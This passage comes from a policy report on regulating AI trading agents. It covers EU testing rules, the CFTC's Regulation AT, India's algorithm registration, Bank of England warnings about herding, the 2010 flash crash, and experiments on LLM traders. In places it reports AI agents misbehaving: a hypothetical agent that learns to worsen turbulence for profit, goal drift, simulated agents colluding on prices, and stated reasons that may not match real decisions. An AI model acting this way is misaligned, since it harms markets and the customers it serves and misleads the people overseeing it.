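A supplier of specialist trading software might promise in a contract that its product meets RTS 6. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less reason to promise this, since it did not design the model for trading and a small trading firm has little bargaining power with the developer.

An AI agent's test results are also harder to repeat. A conventional program normally produces the same order every time it gets the same inputs, so a single pass is useful evidence of how it will behave. An AI agent can receive the same news twice and buy only one of those times. Settings that reduce randomness help, but a slightly reworded headline can still change the result. The firm therefore has to run each scenario many times and estimate how often the agent makes a mistake.

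If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 runs without a failure only just rule out a failure rate of 1%, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, the firm could still face almost ten bad ones a day. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, and would have to repeat them the next month. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the test.

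Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA's briefing gives a figure for an acceptable failure rate. Read literally, RTS 6 requires methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", which no finite number of runs can establish for this agent.

### Do the rules assume a fixed program?

There is a good case that existing duties already cover AI in live trading. Price collars, throttles and kill switches work the same way whether an order came from a formula or a language model. RTS 6 was also written on the expectation that firms would buy algorithms from others, so it places responsibility on the firm using them. A firm that cannot show its agent is safe can choose not to use it.

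The duties that apply before launch fit AI agents less well. These duties presuppose a program that stays the same between updates, that passes or fails a test, and that somebody at the firm can explain. A large AI model may meet none of these conditions. An agent can write out reasons for a trade, which would help compliance staff, but those reasons may not reflect what produced the decision.

The rules probably cover AI agents but give less protection than they do for ordinary software, because firms can rely less on testing. A sensible firm would compensate with tighter limits. RTS 6 already requires cautious limits when an algorithm is first deployed, and the Paris firm could apply them to every new version of the model, letting it trade in ten shares for a few days before it trades in 200. Firms also have to guess what failure rate regulators will tolerate for different kinds of error.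 Regulators could state these rates, though they would find it uncomfortable.

None of this would do much about interaction between agents. Suppose forty firms use the same model and all adopt a new version in the same week. Their agents used to disagree about how to read a profit warning, but now they all sell. Every agent has passed its own firm's tests. RTS 6 forbids an algorithm from contributing to disorderly trading, and that wording is broad enough to cover this case. But no firm can test its agent against 39 others it has no access to, and the annual stress test only shows whether a firm's own systems can cope with more volume.

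A regulator is better placed to find out whether firms trade with the same model. It can demand details of their strategies and controls, so it could ask each firm which model it uses and when it updates that model. EU financial firms must also keep a register of their technology suppliers under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and supervisors collect these registers. The registers would show if forty firms had contracts with the same developer, but not necessarily whether all forty used the same version to trade.

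## Registering trading algorithms in the United States and India

MiFID II lets a regulator ask a firm about its algorithms but does not require firms to register each one. Two regulators tried to track algorithmic trading more closely. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, spent more than four years on a rule that would have required large automated traders to register, then dropped it. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) adopted a scheme in 2025 under which stock exchanges approve and number the algorithms that retail investors use.

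### Who would have had to register

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. US law mainly requires people to register with the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), if they handle customers' money or advise on trades. A firm that trades only for itself can therefore be one of the biggest participants in a market without registering.

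The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, in December 2015. It would have required firms to register as "floor traders" if they traded for themselves, used algorithms and had direct electronic access to a futures exchange. These firms would have had to run pre-trade controls, test and monitor their algorithms, preserve their source code and send the exchanges a compliance report every year. Their brokers and the exchanges would also have run controls on each order.

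Under Regulation AT, a firm would have registered once with the CFTC, however many algorithms it used, and the CFTC would not have received a list of them.

Some commenters estimated that thousands of firms and individuals would have to register. In response, the CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), added a minimum trading volume, which Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* gives as an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months. According to JD Supra, the CFTC expected about 120 firms to meet this minimum, of which 70 were already registered in another capacity and 50 were not. The revision also cut the three sets of checks to two, let a firm hand its own checks to its broker, and replaced the annual report with a shorter certificate.

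A volume threshold gives firms a reason to split. A firm that trades 30,000 contracts a day could divide itself into two companies that trade 15,000 each. The CFTC added an anti-evasion provision to deal with this and conceded that any measure based on volume has limitations.

Average daily volume is a poor measure of how much damage a firm can do in an hour. A firm that trades 5,000 contracts a day trades 625,000 over a six-month period of 125 trading days. If its algorithm malfunctions one morning and trades an extra 500,000 contracts, the accident could be one of the worst in the history of the futures markets, but the firm's daily average would rise only to 9,000, less than half the threshold.

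### The fight over source code

Source code is the text of a program as its programmers wrote it, and it may be a trading firm's most valuable asset. The 2015 proposal would have required firms to keep their source code in a repository, open to inspection under the CFTC's general record-keeping rules. CFTC staff could have asked for it without approval from the commissioners or a court.

The industry objected to the procedure as well as the loss of secrecy. A firm that receives a subpoena can ask a court to narrow or block it before handing anything over, but an ordinary inspection offers no such chance. Opponents also argued that code is more sensitive than a record of past trades, because it reveals what a firm will do next. A leak or a hack at the CFTC could have given a firm's strategy to its rivals.

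In 2016 the CFTC replied that commenters may have misunderstood, and that it had never meant to collect everyone's code routinely. It still rewrote the provision so that staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand for information, to obtain code, and the commissioners would have to approve it.

AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar investors, criticized the revised proposal in *CFTC additional proposals regarding Regulation AT* because the CFTC could still obtain the code through a special call, without a subpoena. The commissioners approved the proposal for public comment by two votes to one in November 2016. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against it mainly because it did not require a subpoena.

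The CFTC had a reasonable case for wanting access to source code. Order records show what an algorithm did, but investigators may need the code to learn why. In a spoofing case, the code may also show intent. But investigators can usually subpoena the code, as they do other evidence, and the CFTC never explained very clearly why a subpoena would be too slow. Giancarlo had the stronger argument, at least for investigations after the event.

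The dispute over source code is partly out of date for AI agents. An agent built on a rented model may have only a few hundred lines of code, which pass news and prices to the model and send its orders to a broker. An investigator who read every line would learn little about why the agent made a particular trade. The reasons, so far as anyone can recover them, are in the model's parameters, which the trading firm does not have, and in the inputs the model received at the time. Logs of those inputs and of the agent's instructions would be more useful than source code, but they are also sensitive, so a new rule on access to logs could start the same dispute.

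### General principles in place of registration

Giancarlo became the CFTC's acting chairman in January 2017, and the agency never put Regulation AT to a final vote. On June 25, 2020, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both versions and four to one to propose three "risk principles" for electronic trading, which the CFTC adopted that December. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) attributes the withdrawal to the feedback the agency had received, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* describes widespread industry opposition.

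The principles apply to exchanges, and each exchange decides how to meet them. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel told its fund clients in *CFTC Actions on Automated Trading* (2020) that the proposal would not apply to them directly but could affect them through the exchanges' rules.

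Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* lists the kinds of disruption the CFTC had in mind, all of which are faults involving a single agent: a malfunctioning system that sends too many messages, a typing error that produces a huge or badly priced order, and a lost connection between a trader's system and the exchange.

An exchange is better placed than a broker to deal with herding. A futures contract normally trades on only one exchange, whereas shares in a US company trade on many venues. If 10,000 agents at ten brokers all sell the same oil contract, that exchange receives every order and can slow or pause the market. Exchanges could also trace orders to some extent without Regulation AT. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, requires each order to carry an operator's identifier and to show whether a person or a machine entered it.

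### India's numbered algorithms

SEBI issued its first guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012, when brokers and institutions were the main users. Retail investors later gained access through brokers' APIs, which let outside programs send instructions to a broker's system. Some investors wrote their own programs, and others subscribed to strategies from vendors that SEBI did not regulate. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular of 4 February, sets out the scheme for both groups.

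A vendor, or "algo provider", must first get onto an exchange's list of accepted providers, a step called empanelment. The broker then checks the provider and asks the exchange to approve each algorithm. If the exchange approves, it issues an identifier that every order from that algorithm must carry. The exchange can then use a kill switch on that identifier alone, without stopping the broker's other customers from trading. Changes to an approved algorithm also need the exchange's approval.

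Investors who write their own algorithms face a lighter rule and must register them, through their broker, only if they exceed a set number of orders per second. They may share the algorithms only with close family, as QuantInsti's *SEBI’s New Framework for Safer Retail Algo Trading* explains. SEBI left the threshold to the exchanges, which set it at ten orders per second on each exchange in their implementation standards of May 2025. Orders below that rate carry a generic tag that marks them as algorithmic but does not identify the algorithm.

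SEBI also separates "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic users do not know. A black-box provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst, the licence for people who recommend investments. It must keep a research report on each algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A provider can therefore keep its method secret from customers as long as a licensed person or firm takes responsibility for the algorithm, an option that Regulation AT did not offer.

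In India, the broker carries most of the responsibility. It handles customers' complaints about algorithms and must monitor its API for prohibited activity. When a vendor connects through that API, SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the vendor as its agent. An Indian broker would therefore find it much harder than Robinhood to disclaim responsibility for an outside AI agent.

### Where an AI agent would fit

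A company that sells a stock-picking AI agent to Indian investors would almost certainly be a black-box provider, since nobody could reproduce the agent's choices from a description of its logic. The research report would be awkward to write, because it could explain what data the agent reads and how it performed in tests, but not why it will pick one share over another next month. If the underlying model changes every month, the provider may have to register a new algorithm each time. SEBI could decide that a new model version leaves the "logic" unchanged, but that would defeat much of the purpose of requiring registration.

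The rules are less clear when a customer connects a general-purpose model and tells it to look for bargains. The lighter rule describes investors who use their own programming knowledge to develop algorithms, but this customer has only written a one-sentence instruction. The model's developer does not sell trading strategies and may not know that the customer is trading. The NSE, India's largest stock exchange, defines automated trading as software that generates orders "upon the fulfillment of certain specified parameters", without manual entry, and a standing instruction to find bargains hardly specifies any parameters.

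In practice, the order rate would probably determine whether a user must register an agent. An agent that reads the news and trades a few times a day sends far fewer than ten orders a second, so the exchange would not require its user to register it.

### A slow start

SEBI planned to start the scheme on 1 August 2025. It moved the date to 1 October after brokers and vendors asked for more time, and on 30 September SEBI (2025) extended the timetable again. Under the final timetable, brokers joined in stages, with deadlines for registering their first algorithms and taking part in a test session, and the full scheme applied to every broker from 1 April 2026.

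The scheme had therefore been fully in force for only eight months by December 2026. Neither SEBI nor the exchanges appear to have published how many algorithms they have approved or refused, or how often an exchange has used its kill switch on one. The delays suggest that the work was harder than SEBI expected. *SEBI's New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading*, by the Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, welcomed the added clarity and security but warned of higher compliance costs for brokers and technology companies.

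### What registration buys, and at what price

| | Regulation AT, 2016 version | SEBI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Large automated trading firms | Individual algorithms, plus a list of providers |
| Threshold | Average of 20,000 contracts a day | None for a provider's algorithm; ten orders a second for an investor's own |
| Access to the logic | Subpoena or special call, approved by the commissioners | Provider discloses it or registers as a research analyst |
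| Who is mainly responsible | The trading firm | The broker |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2020 | Binding on all brokers since April 2026 |

SEBI may have succeeded where the CFTC failed partly because it regulated a different group. Regulation AT would have applied to about 120 large firms with valuable secrets and good lawyers. SEBI's scheme applies to brokers it already supervised and to vendors who gained a recognised status they had lacked. The vendors had a reason to join, because an Indian broker cannot offer an algorithm that the exchange has not approved.

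A register mainly helps exchanges act quickly when something goes wrong. If a vendor's faulty update makes its algorithm buy the same share repeatedly for 500 customers, an Indian exchange can see one identifier on all the bad orders and stop them together. Without the identifier, staff would have to work out what the 500 accounts had in common. MiFID II's algorithm codes are less useful here because each firm assigns its own. With a register, the regulator also knows whom to question and can penalize a provider by removing it from the list, which causes the provider to lose its customers.

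A large broker can spread the cost of approvals over many customers, but a programmer with one good idea and 50 subscribers may give up. Approval also takes time, which discourages small improvements and may delay repairs. Some investors will take an exchange's approval as a sign that an algorithm makes money, although the exchange has checked only that it behaves properly.

Thresholds are meant to keep these costs down, but they work badly for AI agents. An investor who needs 16 orders a second could avoid India's threshold by running two programs through two brokers at eight each, though this takes some effort and an exchange that looks for it could probably catch it. The larger gap involves no evasion. When 10,000 agents each send one sell order in the same minute, the market receives about 167 orders a second, but each agent is sending at one six-hundredth of India's threshold. Regulation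 AT would not have covered them either. If each agent traded five futures contracts a day, together they would trade 50,000, two and a half times the volume at which a single firm would have had to register.

Lowering the threshold to zero would put all 10,000 agents on the register without showing what they have in common. Neither scheme was designed to record which AI model an algorithm relies on, and MiFID II's codes don't record it either. A field for the model and its version would be easy to add. A regulator could then see in advance how much trading depended on one model, though this would not stop the agents from selling together.

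### The CFTC returns to the subject

In September 2026 the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on financial technology. The first, on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance", took place on October 28, with no proposed rule on its agenda. One session covered how very advanced AI might change derivatives markets. The other covered whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when an autonomous agent trades for someone, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

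EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that in his keynote, Chairman Michael Selig used the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up some of the cryptocurrency to help run the network in return for a reward, and spends the reward on groceries. He asked whether the developer of such software should register, who is responsible for what it does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role.

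These questions differ from those of 2015, when regulators drafting Regulation AT assumed that the firm running an algorithm should register and the debate was over how large the firm had to be. The owner of Selig's refrigerator is also running an algorithm, but it would make no sense to require every such household to register. The developer is therefore the obvious candidate, as it was for the members of Congress who put a similar question to the SEC in June. But, as in India, the developer may not know about the trading.

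Selig also thought agents might give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that only institutions can now afford. But he warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways. Correlated trading is an interaction harm, which neither Regulation AT's registration test nor the list of disruptions behind the risk principles addressed.

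The speakers came mostly from industry. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) named the heads of three companies, Ornn, Architect and Liquid Compute, along with Andrew Kayiira of the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds. Press coverage focused on Selig and included little about the panellists' views. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he promised an approach mindful of the risks and asked the industry for its views.

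Hong Kong also plans to issue guidance on AI agents. In a 2024 circular, its securities regulator told firms to treat using language models for investment advice as high-risk and to have a person check the output.

The CFTC does not appear to have proposed any rule on agents since the forum. On December 3 it proposed stronger protections for retail customers in derivatives markets, in a document whose title includes the word "identification". The CFTC presented these protections as a response to the growth in retail trading, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026). Its announcement did not address Selig's question about who stands behind an agent.

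## The Bank of England and the risk of many agents reacting alike

When many traders sell at once, losses can reach banks and funds that took no part in the selling. Correlated trading, which Selig raised at the CFTC's forum, therefore concerns central banks too. Bank of England officials have warned about AI's possible role in it since at least 2024, citing flash crashes as a precedent. In the best-documented flash crash, on 6 May 2010, ordinary trading algorithms left a market with almost no buyers in 13 minutes.

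### The flash crash of 2010

US shares were already falling that afternoon on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., to protect its shares against further losses, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* puts the order at about $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used an algorithm set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

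SEC and CFTC staff spent nearly five months investigating what happened next, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes the main findings, released on 30 September. Fast trading firms bought many of the first contracts. These firms earn small margins on huge numbers of trades and try to hold very little at any moment, so they soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

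The sell algorithm counted all of this trading as volume, so it sold faster. When volume was 10,000 contracts a minute, the 9% rule meant selling 900. If fast firms passed contracts around until volume reached 40,000, the algorithm would sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived to hold them.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term sellers as a group had sold a net 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers had bought about 50,000. That left 30,000 with traders who did not want to hold them for long. Some of these traders sold shares to offset the futures they had bought, which spread the fall to the stock market. Waiting orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell to a quarter of their morning level. The E-mini lost more than 5% in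 under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The original seller's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising.

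Individual shares fared worse. The sudden fall set off automatic stops that many trading firms had built into their own systems. Because these firms withdrew while the exchanges stayed open, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier, some of them at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

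People still argue about the cause. CME objected that the mutual fund's order was a small part of the day's volume, and in 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to spoofing the same market, including on the day of the crash. But the programs did what their owners had set them to do, and neither explanation depends on a malfunction like Knight Capital's.

### Val, Flo and the Bank's case

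Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) describes two imaginary AI traders.

"Val" estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price is wrong. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to it and human traders will leave, as they did when computers became faster at trading on economic news. Firms then settle on the most profitable design, and little money goes to traders with different views. In Hall's view, the limits of human traders help keep a market stable, because people who each have only part of the information disagree. A market full of Vals would be more accurate on most days, but they could all be wrong at once during an event the models had not learned to handle.

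Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. Other firms hired mathematicians to make the same kind of trades, and Russia's 1998 financial crisis brought the fund close to collapse. The comparison is a good warning about crowded trades, but it also shows that people can crowd into them without AI. Hall called his prediction an intuition. He accepted that AI traders might be as varied as human ones, and thought they might even add variety at first.

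"Flo" tries to predict what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most in turbulent markets and start making them more turbulent. Hall warned that this incentive could stay hidden on normal days and become apparent only when a shock hit. A later FPC report made a similar point about bots learning to profit from volatility, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

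Flo is harder to classify than Val. It harms the market by pursuing the goal its owner gave it, and a large enough Flo could do so alone. Hall therefore aims his remedies for Flo at the firm, which should train the agent on the regulator's rulebook, test it alongside other agents, and search it for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. He would hold the trading manager responsible for what the agent does, and he wants every such algorithm to have a kill switch.

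These warnings were about the future, and in October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The same committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. It promised tests focused on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

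By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Liquidity here means the willingness of other traders to take the opposite side of a trade, which disappeared in 2010.

The FPC's own assessment came two weeks later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents could speed up movements of investments and deposits even if each one works as intended. The committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system, but wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Of the firms surveyed, 2% had highly autonomous agents. The 46% whose agents could act within defined restrictions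 and the 22% whose agents had "conditional autonomy" may follow.

In her June speech, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, put cyberattacks ahead of herding as the Bank's most urgent worry about AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also gives a current example of similar trading not caused by AI agents, in which hedge funds with borrowed money and similar strategies seem to have pushed up French government borrowing costs by cutting their positions.

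### How alike is too alike?

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives drifted. US officials put more emphasis on shared models. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described traders relying on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

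A shared model and similar prompts are separate causes of agents reacting alike. One firm could tell its agent to buy shares that have fallen while another firm, renting the same model, tells its agent to sell them. Agents running on different models might sell on the same morning if both were told to "protect my savings if the market turns". Goal drift starts inside a single agent. An agent told to keep risk low might gradually come to treat any loss as unacceptable and sell at the first dip. If a widely used model causes the drift, many agents could drift the same way.

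Agents don't have to behave identically to cause trouble. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy or sell 100 shares, with equal odds. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical gap between buying and selling is about 10,000 shares. Now let any two agents' decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For *n* agents, the typical gap grows by a factor of

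√(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 10,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 10, so the typical gap is 100,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.1, the gap is about 316,000 shares. The stock in the earlier example trades 10,000 shares a minute, so a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice between any two agents, increases the typical gap from one minute's worth of trading to ten.

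Agents that use different models and serve different customers can still pose a risk if they share even a slight tendency. But human investors' decisions are correlated too, so the Bank's argument depends on whether agents' decisions are more correlated than those of the people they replace.

### Do language models follow the herd?

The best-known experiment suggests that AI agents herd less than people do. Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee reported it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with finance professionals.

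In the basic game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price adjusts after every trade to reflect what the trade reveals. If the first trader buys, the price rises from 50 to 70, because the purchase suggests that the trader's hint pointed to 100. If the second trader's hint points to 0, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. Buying because the first trader bought is herding, and it loses money on average.

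The models mostly relied on their own hints and made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In a version of the game where the price adjusts too slowly and following others can be profitable, Hansen and Lee got the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximize profit. Other variations showed that the models had acquired some human biases.

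This is good evidence that AI could reduce one kind of herding, in which people ignore what they know and copy the crowd. The result is less reassuring about the kind that mainly worries the Bank. The game gives every trader a separate hint. If the asset is worth 100 and 100 agents each follow their own hint, about 70 buy and 30 sell. But agents that read the same headline with the same model may in effect share one hint, and the tendency to follow hints, which looks sensible in the game, would then make them trade alike. If each follows the shared hint 97% of the time, about 97 of the 100 end up on the same side, and 30% of the time it is the wrong side.

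In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues put language models into a laboratory market in which human traders tend to create bubbles. Some markets contained copies of a single model and others mixed several. The models generally kept the price close to the asset's known value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's. This fits Hall's description of Val rather well, with traders who think more alike producing better prices in normal conditions. The experiment did not show what happens when the shared estimate of value is wrong, because the rules gave every trader the information needed to work out the asset's value.

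Prompts seem to matter at least as much as models. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with a working order book and told different agents to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The agents stuck to their roles, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could produce correlated trading. The same result suggests that trading would stay varied if customers gave their agents different instructions, but real customers may not do so, particularly if a broker offers a menu of suggested prompts.

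Simulations of agents that learn by trial and error are less encouraging. Hall cites a 2024 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which such agents learned to collude, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Central Banking summarizes a European Central Bank paper in which both language models and Q-learning programs, which learn the value of each action from its results, worsened market distress.

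There is little evidence from real markets. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which might be a sign of herding. But these funds were few and small, and did not use today's language models.

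The Bank is running an experiment with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a body owned by central banks, that may eventually help explain why AI agents react alike. The experiment, Project Logos, compares AI portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says the project will study how the AI managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. A BIS summary adds that it will examine amplification under stress and explore ways of changing the agents' behaviour. BIS launched Logos in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results.

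Logos is about how managers divide money between investments, so it may be of little use for understanding a crash that lasts 13 minutes. For slower crises, the Bank has another method, in which it asks banks and funds how they would respond to a shock, tells them what the others plan to do, and asks again. In one such exercise, which involved about 50 firms and ended in 2024, some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make. No firm could have found this mismatch by testing only itself. If firms agreed to hand over copies of their AI agents, the Bank could run the same kind of exercise on the agents themselves. It was considering a stress test of AI's effects in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

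### What happens when trading resumes

Breeden suggested that markets with AI agents might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market. The US already has a market-wide circuit breaker for shares. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again if it falls 13%, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. London pauses trading in individual shares but has no market-wide circuit breaker.

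A pause in trading can stop a chain of sales even if no seller changes its plans. In the earlier example, ten agents sell at $98, $97 and so on down to $89, and each sale pushes the price down by $1. If a circuit breaker stops trading at $93, five agents have sold and the price has already reached the sixth agent's level. If nothing changes during the pause, the sixth agent sells when trading reopens and the price continues down to $88. But if a buyer arrives and takes the sixth agent's 1,000 shares at $93, the price holds and the other four agents never sell their 4,000 shares.

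The five-second pause in 2010 worked in much this way, because some traders wanted to buy once they had a moment to act. Such buyers could be scarcer if many agents are built on one model, because the likely buyers may read the news during the pause and reach the same conclusion as the sellers. Thousands of agents might also interpret the halt itself as a reason to sell.

Longer pauses give people time to step in, but they don't help much if the bad news is real. The US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. On two of those days the market fell further after it reopened, ending 9.5% and 12% down.

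Pauses can also make investors sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit the first limit within a quarter of an hour. It hit the second only a minute or two after trading resumed, probably because investors rushed to sell before they were locked in. Regulators suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days. AI agents could make such a rush faster, since the thresholds are public. Placing the two limits further apart, as the US does, reduces the problem.

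Barr and the FPC both worry about agents that move customers' savings as soon as another bank looks safer. Deposits are even harder to deal with than shares, because a bank that pauses withdrawals may convince everyone that it is bankrupt, while an exchange can pause trading in a share without suggesting that the company is.

### Turning off the agents

Unlike a circuit breaker, a market-wide kill switch for agents would let everyone else keep trading. That seems more precise, but stopping the agents could remove buyers as well as sellers.

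Suppose that in a falling market agents want to buy 40,000 shares and sell 30,000, while people want to buy 10,000 and sell 30,000.

| | Shares to buy | Shares to sell | Excess selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trades | 50,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| All agents stop | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Only selling agents stop | 50,000 | 30,000 | None |

Turning off all the agents doubles the excess selling, even though they placed half of the original sell orders. With different numbers, turning them off could just as easily reduce it, and an official would have to know which case applied while prices were falling. In 2010, firms' own safeguards showed the danger in individual shares by removing buyers from markets that stayed open.

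Stopping only the agents that sell looks better in the table, but the benefit would be hard to repeat. An agent that buys during a crash usually does so to sell soon afterwards. If its owner thinks regulators might forbid that sale, the owner will keep the agent out of the next crash. Customers whose agents were trying to sell would also be stuck with their losses, while people who trade by hand could still sell.

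Breeden described the switch as a response to "faulty AI models". It would suit a bad update that makes fifty firms' agents malfunction at once, if someone could identify the model quickly. But the FPC expects that agents that work properly can also cause harm, and in that case there would be no faulty model to identify.

It is also unclear who would operate the switch. An exchange can stop its own market within seconds, but it can't see trading across all markets or tell which model an agent uses. The FPC can make recommendations to the FCA, which must either comply or explain why not, but that procedure is much too slow for a flash crash. In the US, the SEC can suspend trading on an entire exchange for up to 90 days, but only after notifying the president, who may object. A switch that had to work within minutes would need automatic triggers or an official with authority to act alone, and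 firms would want to know in advance who would pay if that official were wrong.

An AI developer could stop many agents faster than any regulator could, either deliberately or by accident, by cutting off access to its model. If a popular model went offline on a bad trading day, the agents that depend on it could not trade, and their customers would still own whatever the agents had bought. A central bank can ask firms to prepare for such an outage, as it does for other technology failures, but no financial regulator decides when an American AI company turns off its model.

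Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents, so that they would hold back from selling in a crash. This would address the cause more directly, but each customer has a reason to refuse, because an agent that waits while others sell gets the lowest price. The idea would probably work only if regulators required it of everyone, which would mean making customers accept losses for the benefit of the market.

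## Experiments in which pricing and trading agents collude

Agents that tacitly collude to keep prices high make money for the firms that use them, whereas agents that all sell in the same minute hurt their own customers along with everyone else. Firms that profit from collusion have little reason to stop it, and it can occur without a crisis and go on for years without anyone noticing.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can calculate the competitive price. Agents often charged more than that, but economists disagree about why, and about how likely this is outside the laboratory.

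### Why cutting the price may not pay

Many pricing experiments use the same small market. Two sellers, A and B, each make a product for $1 a unit and choose their prices at the same moment, over and over. The products are similar but not identical, so a seller who charges a little more keeps some customers. In each period, A sells

100*x*<sub>A</sub> / (1 + *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>) units,

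where *x* = e<sup>4(2 − *p*)</sup> for a seller charging *p* dollars. The 1 represents people who buy from neither.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Joint monopoly | $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A cuts its price | $1.65 | $1.925 | $41.15 | $19.49 |

When both sellers charge $1.473, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both products would charge $1.925. Two separate sellers would also like to charge that much, but each is tempted to undercut the other, since A, for example, gains $7.40 in one period by dropping to $1.65.

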